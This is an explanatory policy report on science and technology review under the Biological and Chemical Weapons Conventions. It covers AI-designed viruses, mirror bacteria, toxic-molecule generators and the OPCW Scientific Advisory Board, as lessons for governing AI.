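# Science and technology review in the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, and its use as a model for monitoring AI

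## What the two conventions ban and how they define it

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) outlaw weapons made from germs, toxins and poisonous chemicals. An older agreement, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, had forbidden only the use of such weapons, so states could still make and store them. The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It was the first multilateral treaty to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, and it now has 189 States Parties (countries bound by it), according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The CWC opened for signature in 1993 and came into force in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the CWC's own body in The Hague, receives declarations from governments and sends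 inspectors to check them.

Neither treaty expires, but chemistry and biology change every year. The members therefore need a way to find out whether a discovery has made possible a new weapon that the ban doesn't cover, or has made cheating easier to hide. Diplomats call this science and technology review. Members of any agreement to limit advanced AI would face the same problem in a faster-moving field, and could draw on half a century of good and bad experience with the two conventions.

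### The words of the bans

Article I of the BWC, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, bars a State Party from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping two kinds of things. The first is "microbial or other biological agents" and toxins (poisons of the kind that living organisms produce) "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, which include protection and "prophylactic" uses (preventing disease). The second is any weapon, equipment or means of delivery designed to use those agents or toxins for hostile purposes or in armed conflict. A vaccine laboratory may therefore hold a dangerous bacterium in amounts that suit its research, but nobody may hold even one bomb designed to spread it. Article I does not list use among the forbidden acts, but UNODA says the convention "effectively prohibits" it, presumably because a state can hardly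 use a weapon that it may not possess.

Article II of the CWC is longer and more exact. It classes all "toxic chemicals and their precursors" (the ingredients used to make them) as chemical weapons, "except where intended for purposes not prohibited". The exception applies only as long as the types and quantities fit those purposes. A toxic chemical is one whose "chemical action on life processes" can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm humans or animals, regardless of its origin or how it was made.

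Four purposes are lawful under the CWC:

- peaceful work, including industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military activity that does not depend on poisoning as a method of warfare (burning a toxic rocket fuel, for instance)
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control

Munitions specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are chemical weapons too, and so is equipment specifically designed for use with such munitions. Each part counts as a chemical weapon on its own, even if a government stores the shells and the chemical separately. Toxins fall under both treaties because they are chemicals that living things make. The CWC lists two toxins by name, ricin (from the castor bean) and saxitoxin (from cyanobacteria), as the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains.

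### Chlorine and the general purpose criterion

It is lawful to disinfect drinking water with chlorine and to make plastics from it. The world uses more than 55 million tonnes a year, according to *What is a chemical weapon?*, an April 2018 explainer by the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, published by The Trench.

In a report issued in January, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped at least one pressurised cylinder of chlorine on the Syrian town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, about 300 metres from a hospital (OPCW, 2026). The cylinder burst and the gas spread through the valley, injuring 35 people whom the investigators could name and affecting dozens more. The chlorine was the same element that waterworks buy, but it was a chemical weapon because of the purpose it was used for.

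This rule, that a substance is legal or illegal depending on the purpose for which someone holds it, is called the general purpose criterion. It makes arguments about hardware less important than they seem. Chlorine meant for an attack is a chemical weapon whatever container it is in, even if one could dispute whether an industrial gas cylinder is a munition "specifically designed" to do harm.

Nobody can inspect an intention, so the words about types and quantities give the test something measurable. The OPCW calls this the principle of consistency. A laboratory could plausibly keep a few grams of nerve agent for testing gas masks, but not several tonnes. Article I of the BWC rests on the same reasoning, and PreventionWeb's *Biological Agents* describes the criterion as embodied in that treaty's definition of prohibited activities.

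The criterion also keeps both treaties applicable as science advances. Zanders stressed on The Trench that prohibition is the default under the CWC and that lawful purposes are exceptions to it. A chemist who invents a new poison for use in war has therefore made an illegal weapon from the day of its invention, even if no diplomat has heard of it. In *New Technologies and the Loophole in the Convention*, an editorial in the bulletin they ran on the treaty, Meselson and Perry Robinson (1994) called the criterion "the heart of the Convention" because it covers toxic chemicals that nobody has yet discovered and still allows legitimate uses of known ones.

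### What the schedules do

The criterion determines what is illegal, but it doesn't help inspectors decide which chemical plants to visit. For that, the CWC has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, in an annex. The guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* sort chemicals by the danger they pose and how much lawful use they have. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no lawful use, such as past warfare agents and their close chemical relatives. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk, including some that armies have used as weapons.

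Listed chemicals are subject to declarations and inspections. States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only in small volumes and under strict OPCW supervision. The rules for Schedule 3 chemicals are much lighter. In Britain, for example, a site that expects to make more than 30 tonnes of one in the coming year must declare this in advance, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies.

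According to the annex, the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". Chlorine is not on any of them, and Zanders gave two reasons for this on The Trench. The negotiators of the late 1980s and early 1990s did not believe that anyone would again choose chlorine, last used as a weapon in the First World War, and the volumes traded would have overwhelmed any inspection system. Chlorine intended for an attack is therefore as illegal as sarin, but chlorine producers have no routine duty under the schedules to declare their output or receive inspectors.

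That gap is narrower for some other unlisted chemicals. The WTO notes in a guide to export rules that states must also declare plants that produce "discrete organic chemicals", a broad class of carbon compounds, with extra requirements for those containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. An unlisted organic poison might therefore come from a factory that the OPCW already knows about, though it would still get less scrutiny than a listed one.

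The annex's wording goes against treating its lists of chemicals as the ban itself, but doing so is tempting because lists are more concrete than purposes. Zanders observed that Russia tends to put more weight on the schedules than on the general purpose criterion, including in its positions on chlorine. A government that equates the ban with the schedules will see the legal status of every unlisted chemical as unsettled.

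### The BWC has neither lists nor inspectors

None of the BWC's 15 articles lists agents or provides for inspections, partly because of when the treaty was negotiated. In The Trench's *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*, Zanders pointed out that the BWC negotiations ended in 1971, 21 years before those for the CWC. In those years the cold war ended, a US-Soviet missile treaty made on-site inspection normal, and the Iran-Iraq War showed what chemical weapons do to soldiers and civilians.

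In the early 1990s a group of government experts known as VEREX examined 21 possible ways of checking compliance with the BWC, from watching scientific publications to interviewing staff on site, and concluded that some of them could help if states combined them. States then began negotiating a legally binding protocol in the BWC Ad Hoc Group. The group's 1999 draft had headings for lists of agents and toxins, for equipment and for thresholds, all still in the square brackets that mark text not yet agreed. The talks collapsed in 2001. *Verifying the BWC* (Revill, 2023), a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes the plan at that time for an organisation of about 250 people that would carry out some 100 visits and inspections a year for $30 million.

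The BWC instead has meetings and a four-person secretariat, which together cost about $2.1 million in 2023, according to Revill. The OPCW's budget that year was $81.2 million, of which $32.4 million went to verification, including 162 inspections of chemical facilities.

States Parties to the BWC exchange information every year about high-risk laboratories, disease outbreaks, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and similar matters. They can consult one another over a suspicion, or take a complaint to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, each government has had to judge the others' compliance from its own resources, according to UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023). Countries without a good intelligence service have few resources for this. Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings for non-governmental organisations, nevertheless argued in CBW Events'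 *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons never spread as widely as many commentators had feared, and that the BWC deserves a major part of the credit. That is plausible but hard to prove without inspections.

### Four ways in which science can undermine a definition

An advance in science can weaken these bans in four distinct ways. It is worth keeping them apart, because they call for different repairs.

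A new weapon may fall outside the wording of the ban. The CWC defines a toxic chemical by its chemical action and its harm to humans or animals. This excludes a compound that kills only crops, and the treaty mentions herbicides as a method of warfare only in its preamble. The definition would also exclude something that disables people by purely physical means. The BWC's wording is looser and so harder to evade. It covers "other biological agents" as well as microbes, and toxins whatever their origin, including synthetic ones. According to PreventionWeb, there are still grey areas, such as agents that alter behaviour, or use in peacekeeping and counter-terrorism, where it is less obvious that there is an armed conflict. Only the States Parties can close such a gap, by amending the text or by agreeing on how to read it (the BWC's members call such an agreement an additional understanding).

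A weapon can also be clearly illegal but missing from the lists that guide inspection. Chlorine is an old example. A new nerve agent whose structure no schedule describes is more worrying. Its makers would be in breach of the CWC from the start, but the declaration forms would not cover it. The CWC has a special procedure for updating the schedules to fix this. The BWC doesn't have this problem because it has no lists to fall out of date, but it has no inspectors either.

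Technology can also remove the visible signs by which outsiders recognise a violation, which leaves the law intact but makes evidence harder to find. Revill adapted a British table of warning signs for the BWC that included secretive military laboratories that publish no scientific papers, covert purchases of equipment with both civil and military uses, and patchy annual reports. These signs come largely from past programmes, and a modern one could look quite different. Size is already a poor guide. Revill cited a survey that counted 51 laboratories operating at the highest level of biological containment, about half of them smaller than a tennis court. The CWC also relies on scale, since its definition of a "chemical weapons production facility" excludes plants with a capacity of less than one tonne of a warfare agent. The agent would still be illegal, but the threshold would mean little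 if equipment below that size could produce a militarily useful amount. A treaty needs better means of detection to deal with such changes. Revill mentioned commercial satellite images with a resolution of 30 centimetres and forensic methods that trace biological material, but warned that no single tool could settle a case.

Finally, an advance may widen an exception, most obviously the one for law enforcement. The CWC allows police to use tear gas against a riot but bars soldiers from using it as a method of warfare. It never defines "law enforcement", and in 1994 Meselson and Perry Robinson asked whose law the term meant, where it could be enforced, and by whom. The treaty bars the use of Schedule 1 chemicals for law enforcement but sets no other limit on which chemicals a government may choose. States must declare the chemicals they hold for riot control, but they need not even name those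 they hold for other kinds of law enforcement. Negotiators facing a deadline accepted this vagueness as a compromise. Some states wanted room to use disabling chemicals beyond ordinary policing, and one needed to protect its use of toxic chemicals in executions.

The law enforcement exemption was a fairly small loophole while tear gas was the only practical option. A drug that could reliably immobilise a crowd would make it much larger, especially in the situations described in the Arms Control Association's *Perilous Paths*, where law enforcement, counterinsurgency and low-level conflict overlap. Article II still does not define law enforcement. The BWC's permission for "protective" work carries a comparable risk, because a defensive laboratory may have good reason to study the same agents an attacker would want.

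One invention can do several of these things at once. For example, an incapacitating drug would cause problems under three of the four headings if it were not on any schedule, could be made in a small space and were first sold to a police force.

### Who decides

The CWC's principal organ is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets every year and gives each member one vote. It elects the Executive Council, a group of 41 states that oversees the treaty's daily operation, and appoints the Director-General, who heads the OPCW's permanent staff. Sabrina Dallafior held that post in November 2026, according to *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency. A Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts advises the Director-General. Roughly every five years the Conference holds a special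 session, the Review Conference, to examine how the treaty is working, and this review must take scientific developments into account. Much of the bargaining happens in the regional groups and the Council, so proposals tend to be agreed before they reach the Conference.

The BWC has no such organisation. Its own Review Conference, which also meets about every five years, makes its main decisions. Between these conferences, an annual Meeting of States Parties, three days long in the present cycle, handles budgets and organisation. Governments disagree about whether it may do more. The four-person Implementation Support Unit, inside the UN's disarmament office in Geneva, is the convention's secretariat. According to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling* (2023), the unit services meetings, circulates the annual information exchange and helps governments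 to join and apply the treaty. Each Review Conference since 2006 has had to renew the unit's mandate. The 2022 conference added the BWC Working Group, open to every State Party, to draw up proposals for strengthening the convention, including a mechanism for scientific advice.

Under both treaties, states try to decide by consensus, which means that a decision passes only if no state objects. As Guthrie explained in the CBW Events reports, delegations rarely get all they want, but agreement is possible so long as each thinks the gains outweigh the losses. If consensus fails at the CWC's Conference, then under Article VIII, in the copy at Lewik, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours and tries to persuade the objectors. After that, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide most matters of substance. The BWC Working Group has no equivalent rule and must adopt its final report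 by consensus. That report goes to the next Review Conference, due in 2027. The States Parties are to set the conference's dates at their annual meeting on 14–16 December 2026.

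## Scientific advances that strain the definitions

The diplomats who drafted the two treaties could not know what chemists and biologists would later learn to make, so they defined the banned weapons in general terms. Several advances now test those definitions: molecules that belong to both chemistry and biology, organisms with no counterpart in nature, software that designs agents, and the thousands of toxic molecules such software can propose. In most of these cases, the ban still covers the new development, but the methods for checking compliance do not work well.

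### Toxins, peptides and bioregulators

Botulinum toxin, which a soil bacterium makes, and ricin are poisonous proteins, but they aren't alive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, notes that people sometimes class them as chemical agents even though the BWC covers them. In law they are both chemical and biological. The same is true of some peptides, which are short chains of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), and probably of bioregulators, the substances the body uses to control breathing, blood pressure, sleep and mood. A bioregulator is harmless or even essential in the amounts the body makes, but a larger dose or a modified form can disable or kill.

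Such molecules used to be hard to obtain in quantity. Chemists can now synthesise many of them, engineered microbes can produce others, and AI tools can propose new ones. In February 2024 the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of 150 science academies, gathered experts in Trieste to simulate a meeting of a BWC advisory body. The Partnership's *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) reports that the experts singled out AI-enabled protein design as having "immediate relevance" to the treaty. A tool that quickly designs protein drugs could also design toxins or infectious proteins.

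The CWC covers all of these substances without much difficulty, because its definition of a toxic chemical depends on the chemical's effect on the body. A peptide that sedates people therefore qualifies whether it was extracted from a gland, synthesized in a laboratory or produced by bacteria.

The BWC is vaguer. It never defines "toxin", and the word's usual meaning, a poison, is a poor fit for a substance that every healthy person carries. A 2022 summary by the Implementation Support Unit of what earlier Review Conferences had agreed helps somewhat. *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (Alexanian, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that this summary extends the ban to agents and toxins that people have "artificially created or altered", to their components, and to "synthetically produced analogues" of toxins. But an analogue is a variant of something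 natural, and a peptide that software designed from scratch may have no natural original, so a government could argue that it is not a toxin under the BWC. A government that also belonged to the CWC would gain little from this argument, because the CWC would still ban the peptide as a weapon.

Having two treaties helps much less with monitoring. The BWC has no inspectors, and the CWC's schedules name only two toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. They omit botulinum toxin, which is far more poisonous than either. The CWC's other reporting duties depend largely on tonnage, which is a poor measure of the danger from substances this potent. Between 2011 and 2013, an OPCW working group studied the convergence of chemistry and biology. According to Alexanian and colleagues, it concluded that biological processes might yield "weaponisable quantities" of toxins that kill an adult at a dose of a microgram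 or less. At a microgram per dose, one gram is in theory a million lethal doses. A real attack would waste nearly all of the toxin, but the attacker would still need far less than the one-tonne production capacity at which the CWC starts to treat a plant as a weapons factory.

Bioregulators also complicate the CWC's exception for law enforcement, which has no counterpart in the BWC. A police force that stocked a sedating peptide might have to satisfy both treaties, so its government would have a motive to classify the drug only as a chemical and avoid the BWC. PreventionWeb argues that because the CWC covers toxins, the law against biological warfare should also extend to their use as a "method of warfare". A state that has joined both treaties must obey both, so the stricter rule should apply. But no text explicitly applies this principle to bioregulators, and the OPCW's members have addressed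 only part of the problem, in a decision on chemicals that act on the central nervous system.

### Virus genomes designed with AI

In August 2026 *Science* published *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, in which King, Driscoll and colleagues describe the first complete virus genomes designed with AI. The viruses were bacteriophages, or phages, which infect bacteria and not people. The researchers started from a small, well-studied phage called ΦX174 and used models that had learned patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. According to *AI just created a virus not found in nature*, Kovac's report for *Scientific American*, 16 of the nearly 300 designs worked. The successful phages killed *E. coli* bacteria, including strains that had become resistant to ΦX174. The researchers hope that mixtures of such phages will one day treat infections that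 antibiotics no longer cure.

This result is limited, partly because ΦX174 has a tiny genome. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite a finding that one of the models produced viable phages only within a narrow evolutionary range around known ones. They also found no published study in which anyone had used AI to design a new human pathogen and then tested it in a laboratory. Still, the field has moved quickly. In early 2024, the experts in Trieste listed the inability to scale up to anything as complex as a virus as a limitation of protein design tools. The phage team posted its first results, as *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, the following year, and both events fell between two BWC Review Conferences.

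Suppose a government used the same method to design a virus that infects people, intending to use it in a war. Article I bans "microbial or other biological agents", and those words don't require the agent to have existed in nature first. But the phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" comes straight after the word "toxins", so a lawyer could argue that it applies only to toxins and that the treaty doesn't address artificial microbes. Alexanian and colleagues read the phrase as applying to both, as does the Implementation Support Unit in its summary.

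They also argue that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties, requires readers to consider a treaty's purpose. The BWC's stated purpose, in its preamble, is to "exclude completely the possibility" that anyone will use biological agents as weapons. They add that lawyers commonly interpret broad treaty terms to include new technology, a practice known as evolutionary interpretation. The International Court of Justice reasoned similarly about nuclear arms when it held that the law of war applies to all weapons, whatever their technology. They also cite the BWC's Seventh Review Conference, which declared that Article I covers every advance in the life sciences and any advance in other sciences that is relevant to the treaty.

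Alexanian and colleagues wrote about DNA that machines assemble from digital data, but their reasoning also applies to genomes that software designs. If it doesn't matter how the DNA was made, it is hard to see why it should matter who or what chose the sequence. A government that denied this would have to disown statements its own diplomats helped adopt by consensus.

The main difficulty is detection. Companies that make DNA to order often screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences. In the near term, Chan and colleagues worry less about wholly new pathogens than about known harmful functions encoded in unfamiliar sequences, which this screening may miss. The BWC itself has no list of agents, but many of the companies and export authorities that put its aims into practice rely on lists, which can become outdated just as the CWC's schedules can.

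Keeping dangerous data out of a model's training set offers some protection. The phage team used models whose developers had excluded viruses that infect humans. In a commentary that Kovac quotes, Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University called this commendable but warned that further training on pathogen data could partly undo the protection. They regard it as an open question how easily this could be done and how much protection would be lost.

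### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life uses left-handed amino acids and right-handed DNA. Chemists can make individual molecules of the opposite form, which may be good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of these reversed molecules and could reproduce.

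Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, but in December 2024 more than 30 scientists from ten countries warned in *Science* against trying. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* explains why: key parts of the human immune system would fail to detect a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, a briefing from the research organisation RAND, estimate that mirror life is ten to 30 years away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief for the Secretary-General, reports that mirror life is widely expected to be at least a decade away, though laboratories have already built enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material. The board considers mirror molecules a low risk but self-replicating mirror life an extraordinarily high one.

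A state that built a mirror bacterium as a weapon would clearly breach the BWC, since the bacterium would still be a microbe. NTI's *The INTENT Framework* (2025) reaches the same conclusion on the ground that the treaty's prohibitions depend on purpose rather than technology.

That same feature makes the treaty a poor defence against everyone else. The general purpose criterion depends on why somebody holds an organism, and a scientist who makes a mirror bacterium out of curiosity has an innocent purpose. But if the bacterium escaped, it would be just as dangerous as one made for use as a weapon. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that the first successful experiment might also be the moment when containment becomes impossible, and that creation by any actor could be a global catastrophe. They say that some laboratories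 have already named a viable mirror cell as their goal.

Article I might reach further than this suggests. Its test applies to types of agent as well as to quantities, but the restriction on types has had little effect so far because even smallpox virus has uses in vaccine research. Mirror bacteria could be an exception, since NTI's *Mirror Life Threats* says there is "no practical benefit" in creating them. If the States Parties agreed that a mirror bacterium is a type of agent with no peaceful justification, a government that made one would breach the treaty whatever its motives, and Article IV would oblige every member to prevent others from making one on its territory. Such an agreement would require only an additional understanding at a Review Conference, not an amendment.

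There are good objections to this reading. Most people would call basic research a peaceful purpose even if it has no practical benefit. A biodefence laboratory could say that it needed a sample to develop protection. And a treaty on weapons is an odd instrument for preventing a laboratory accident. But the reading doesn't seem far-fetched. It rests on the factual claim that studying a living mirror cell would yield no useful knowledge that safer research couldn't provide, and a scientific advisory body would be well placed to examine that claim.

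For now the response has come mostly from outside the treaty. Several US funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. Scientists disagree on where research should stop. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some would stop before making mirror ribosomes, the molecular machines that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins. At a panel, Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than broad frameworks that try to foresee every danger, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

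Voluntary restraint may not be enough, because Kalra and colleagues expect few reliable early warning signs. They also think some actors might pursue mirror life because they believe they could control it as a weapon. The BWC already forbids its members to develop such a weapon, but it has no inspectors who might discover the work.

### Design software and model weights

The InterAcademy Partnership's experts said in 2024 that AI tools "produce digital, not physical outputs". A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training and that its abilities depend on, are a computer file, not a microbe, toxin or chemical. The two treaties could apply to them only if using them counts as banned "development" or if the weights themselves count as banned "equipment".

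The argument from development is fairly strong. Both treaties forbid states to develop the weapons as well as make them, and development normally begins with design. A defence ministry that uses a model to design a virus for its army has therefore arguably begun to develop a weapon, even before any laboratory work. The researcher Onzila Aziz takes this view of the CWC in Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI*, arguing that any use of AI to pursue a prohibited goal falls, in principle, under Article I. Article III of the BWC supports a similar conclusion, since it bars members from assisting any state, group of states or international organisation "in any way" to manufacture or acquire the banned items. Giving a model to a foreign weapons programme, knowing what it was for, would seem to count as assistance.

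Neither treaty lists research among the acts it forbids, and a design that nobody builds closely resembles research. A vaccine team might run the same model on the same virus as a weapons program, to predict how the virus will mutate. The ban on "development" can therefore cover what a government does with a model for a hostile purpose, but it doesn't make the model illegal to own or publish. A company that releases a drug design tool has not developed a weapon merely because a stranger could misuse it.

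The argument that AI design tools count as equipment is weaker, because the BWC covers equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes", and a design tool doesn't use an agent. Even a fermenter that a weapons programme bought to grow anthrax probably wouldn't fit that description, although growing the anthrax would be illegal. The CWC is narrower still, since it covers only equipment for use with munitions. Software that steered a spraying drone would come closer to meeting either definition than a model that proposes genomes. Supporters of the argument can still appeal to the BWC's sweeping preamble and to the idea that international law is neutral between technologies.

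The quantity test that outsiders use to infer purpose also fails for software, because one copy is as useful as a thousand. Possession is not unusual either. A survey cited by Chan and colleagues counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. It examined 57 of the most advanced in detail and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. A rule that treated such files as weapons would cover many hospitals and universities, much as a ban on chlorine would cover waterworks.

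*Redefining Biological Weapons* (2025), a paper for NTI's competition for young biosecurity researchers, contends that technology is outpacing the BWC and has created an "accountability vacuum". It proposes redefining biological weapons so that the treaty also covers "cyber-biothreats". The paper has a point about accountability. Aziz makes a similar one about the CWC, whose declarations and inspections concern chemicals and sites, while design work can happen on a computer anywhere. But redefinition seems the wrong solution, because the present wording already covers hostile use, and a definition that names particular technologies invites the argument that it excludes any others.

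It probably makes more sense to monitor the step at which a design is made into physical DNA. Chan and colleagues describe DNA synthesis as the natural place for a safeguard, and Alexanian and colleagues argue that members of the BWC already have a duty to control it. The law is also clearest at this step, because synthetic DNA, unlike a file, can be a component of a biological agent.

The protection that step gives will depend on how hard it remains. In a randomised study of 153 people, which Chan and colleagues summarise, access to AI models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. The gains were much larger for work on a computer. In a 2026 study, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory study tested people working by hand, and machines are taking over some of that work. In one set of tests,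 a laboratory robot correctly assembled DNA by following instructions written by an OpenAI model. If software ran a whole laboratory and made an agent for an attack, the treaties' existing ban on production would apply to the government in charge, but the laboratory would be difficult to find.

### The 2022 study of toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small US company, used a generative AI system called MegaSyn to look for new medicines. Such software normally penalizes molecules that are likely to be toxic. In a study published in 2022, the company's researchers rewarded toxicity instead. According to Aziz, the system generated more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Some were known agents and others were new. The researchers made none of them, so the results were only predictions.

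That list of 40,000 structures was not a stockpile under the CWC, because a toxic chemical is a substance and the structures existed only as data. But the general purpose criterion already covered all of them, since any one would be a chemical weapon if somebody made it for an attack.

The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention can't cover every toxic molecule that a computer program might predict. Some entries cover whole families of related chemicals, but a program that searches for toxicity isn't limited to those families. States added the Novichok nerve agents to the schedules only after an attempted murder in Britain in 2018 had drawn attention to them, and they couldn't repeat that procedure for thousands of molecules that exist only as predictions. Trying would also be unwise, because the schedules are public. Most of the predictions would turn out to be wrong or impractical,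 but the published list would also give attackers the ones that work.

The 2022 study showed only that software could suggest poisons, but later systems do more of a chemist's work. Chan and colleagues describe two early examples, ChemCrow and Coscientist, which connected GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, to specialist tools and robotic equipment to plan and carry out chemical reactions. Aziz also warns that programs that work backwards from a finished molecule to its ingredients may find routes that avoid the precursors governments control. Such routes would also strain the lists of controlled precursors, but the CWC's ban would still apply, because it covers precursors, like toxic chemicals, according to their purpose.

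Aziz also claims that people with limited expertise can now design toxic chemicals without expert help. That may be right about design, but someone still has to make the chemical, keep it stable and deliver it. The OPCW has taken the broader question seriously, and its Scientific Advisory Board has set up a temporary working group on AI.

### Threats to the ban and threats to its monitoring

A virus designed with AI, a toxin with no natural model and a molecule from a generative program would all be illegal as weapons under the existing definitions. They make violations harder to find or the lists more outdated, but they do not require governments to renegotiate a definition. Design software mostly does not require this either, though the States Parties have not yet settled when designing an agent becomes developing a weapon.

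Sedating bioregulators and mirror bacteria pose a more serious problem for the bans themselves. A government could sincerely claim a lawful purpose for sedating bioregulators, and so turn the law enforcement exception into a way around the ban. The danger of mirror bacteria doesn't depend on their purpose, which both treaties rely on to define what is banned. Better sensors or longer lists would not help much with either. Scientists can advise on whether a drug can incapacitate people without killing some of them, or whether a mirror cell has any legitimate use, but the States Parties would have to decide what their treaties permit.

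## How the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention works

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board consists of 25 scientists who meet in The Hague at least once a year. They advise one official, the Director-General, who sends their reports to the member states with a written response. They can't change the Convention's schedules of chemicals, order an inspection or decide what counts as law enforcement.

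### Legal basis and origins

The board's legal basis is three paragraphs of *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Paragraph 21(h) makes the Conference of the States Parties, rather than scientists, responsible for reviewing science. It also requires the Conference to have the Director-General set up a board of independent experts "to enable him" to give specialised advice to the Conference, the Executive Council or States Parties. Formally, then, governments receive this advice from the Director-General. Paragraph 22 requires the Review Conference to consider new science. Paragraph 45 makes the Director-General responsible for running the board and appointing its members, and allows temporary working groups, each of which studies one question.

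The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a scientific advisory board, so governments would have to amend the treaty to abolish the board, whereas they could end the BWC's Implementation Support Unit by letting its mandate lapse.

France first suggested a scientific advisory council in 1987, during the CWC negotiations. As Zanders recounts on The Trench, the French argued that new science could undermine inspections, so the treaty needed a way to adapt. Two years later they added that science transcends national interests and could therefore provide an objective assessment. The idea was too vague to provoke much opposition. It also gained support because many delegations had by then brought in chemists from universities and industry to help design the inspections, and had seen how much they needed such advice.

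Agreement became harder as the proposal became more specific. The main dispute was over how far the board would answer to the Director-General and how far to the governments in the Conference and the Council. The negotiators chose words that each side could read in its own way, a technique Zanders calls constructive ambiguity. This got the board into the treaty but left the dispute unresolved. Diplomats then met for more than four years in a Preparatory Commission to make arrangements for the future OPCW, but did not agree on the board's terms of reference.

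Once the treaty was in force, the member states agreed on the board's terms in about seven months. They now had a legal duty to create a board and a deadline they had set themselves, and a newly appointed Director-General could tell them what he needed. Zanders also points out that Russia, Iran and some other important participants in the earlier talks had not ratified the treaty in time to take a full part. Their absence may have helped. The Conference adopted the terms in December 1997 and amended them in 2004.

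The amended terms of reference, in the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), divide control of the board between the Director-General and governments. The Director-General writes the board's rules of procedure and only has to notify the Council of them. But governments control the pool of candidates, because the terms of reference require the Director-General to choose board members from their nominees. The treaty itself says only that governments "may submit lists of experts".

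The terms also give the board seven functions. It reports on relevant science, coordinates the working groups, answers technical questions from the OPCW's staff, assesses inspection methods, watches for new verification equipment and contributes to Review Conferences. It also advises, "as necessary", on proposals to change the schedules, though only a State Party can make such proposals.

### Members and rules

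Each State Party may nominate one or more experts. The Director-General consults governments and picks 25, aiming for a wide range of scientific fields and fair representation of the world's regions. A term lasts three years, and a member may serve two in a row. The members elect a chair every year.

The Board's members serve "in their individual capacity", which means they do not represent their governments. Britain's foreign ministry wrote in a blog post that this "separates the science from the politics" (FCDO, 2022).

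The board's members are only partly independent of the governments that nominate them. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Ninth Session* (2025) lists the employers of the 23 members who took part in the meeting. Nine worked for or had retired from a military or defence organisation, including bodies in the United States, France, India and Pakistan. Another worked for Malaysia's national authority for the convention. None listed a chemical manufacturer as an employer, although the board's terms of reference name chemical companies among the places to recruit from. Defence scientists are useful on the board because few other people have handled a nerve agent. But a scientist who works for a government and needed its nomination to join is less independent than a tenured professor.

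*Truth, science and chemical weapons* (Smallwood, 2023), a doctoral thesis that dates from about 2010, drew on a long placement inside the OPCW, interviews and documents. Smallwood found that states often use science for political ends, to speed up a policy, slow it down or change the subject. She also found that the way a country treats expert advice at home shows in its relations with international expert advisers.

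The board's rules of procedure, which the OPCW published with the *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), deal with more direct conflicts of interest. Members must immediately tell the Director-General about any activity that could affect their impartiality or appear to, and must also report such activities by their colleagues. The Director-General then informs the rest of the board and may ask the member to give up either the activity or their work on the board.

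The board meets in private. Members sign secrecy agreements, and observers need the Director-General's written permission to attend. Any formal message from the board to a government has to go through the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff. The Director-General may dismiss a member for "just cause", such as a breach of confidentiality, but must give the board the reasons in writing.

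Members try to agree on their conclusions and recommendations. If they can't, their report is to reflect minority views "as appropriate", so one dissenter doesn't have to stop the others from making a recommendation. However, adopting the report as a whole requires consensus, and the rules don't provide for a vote if a member refuses.

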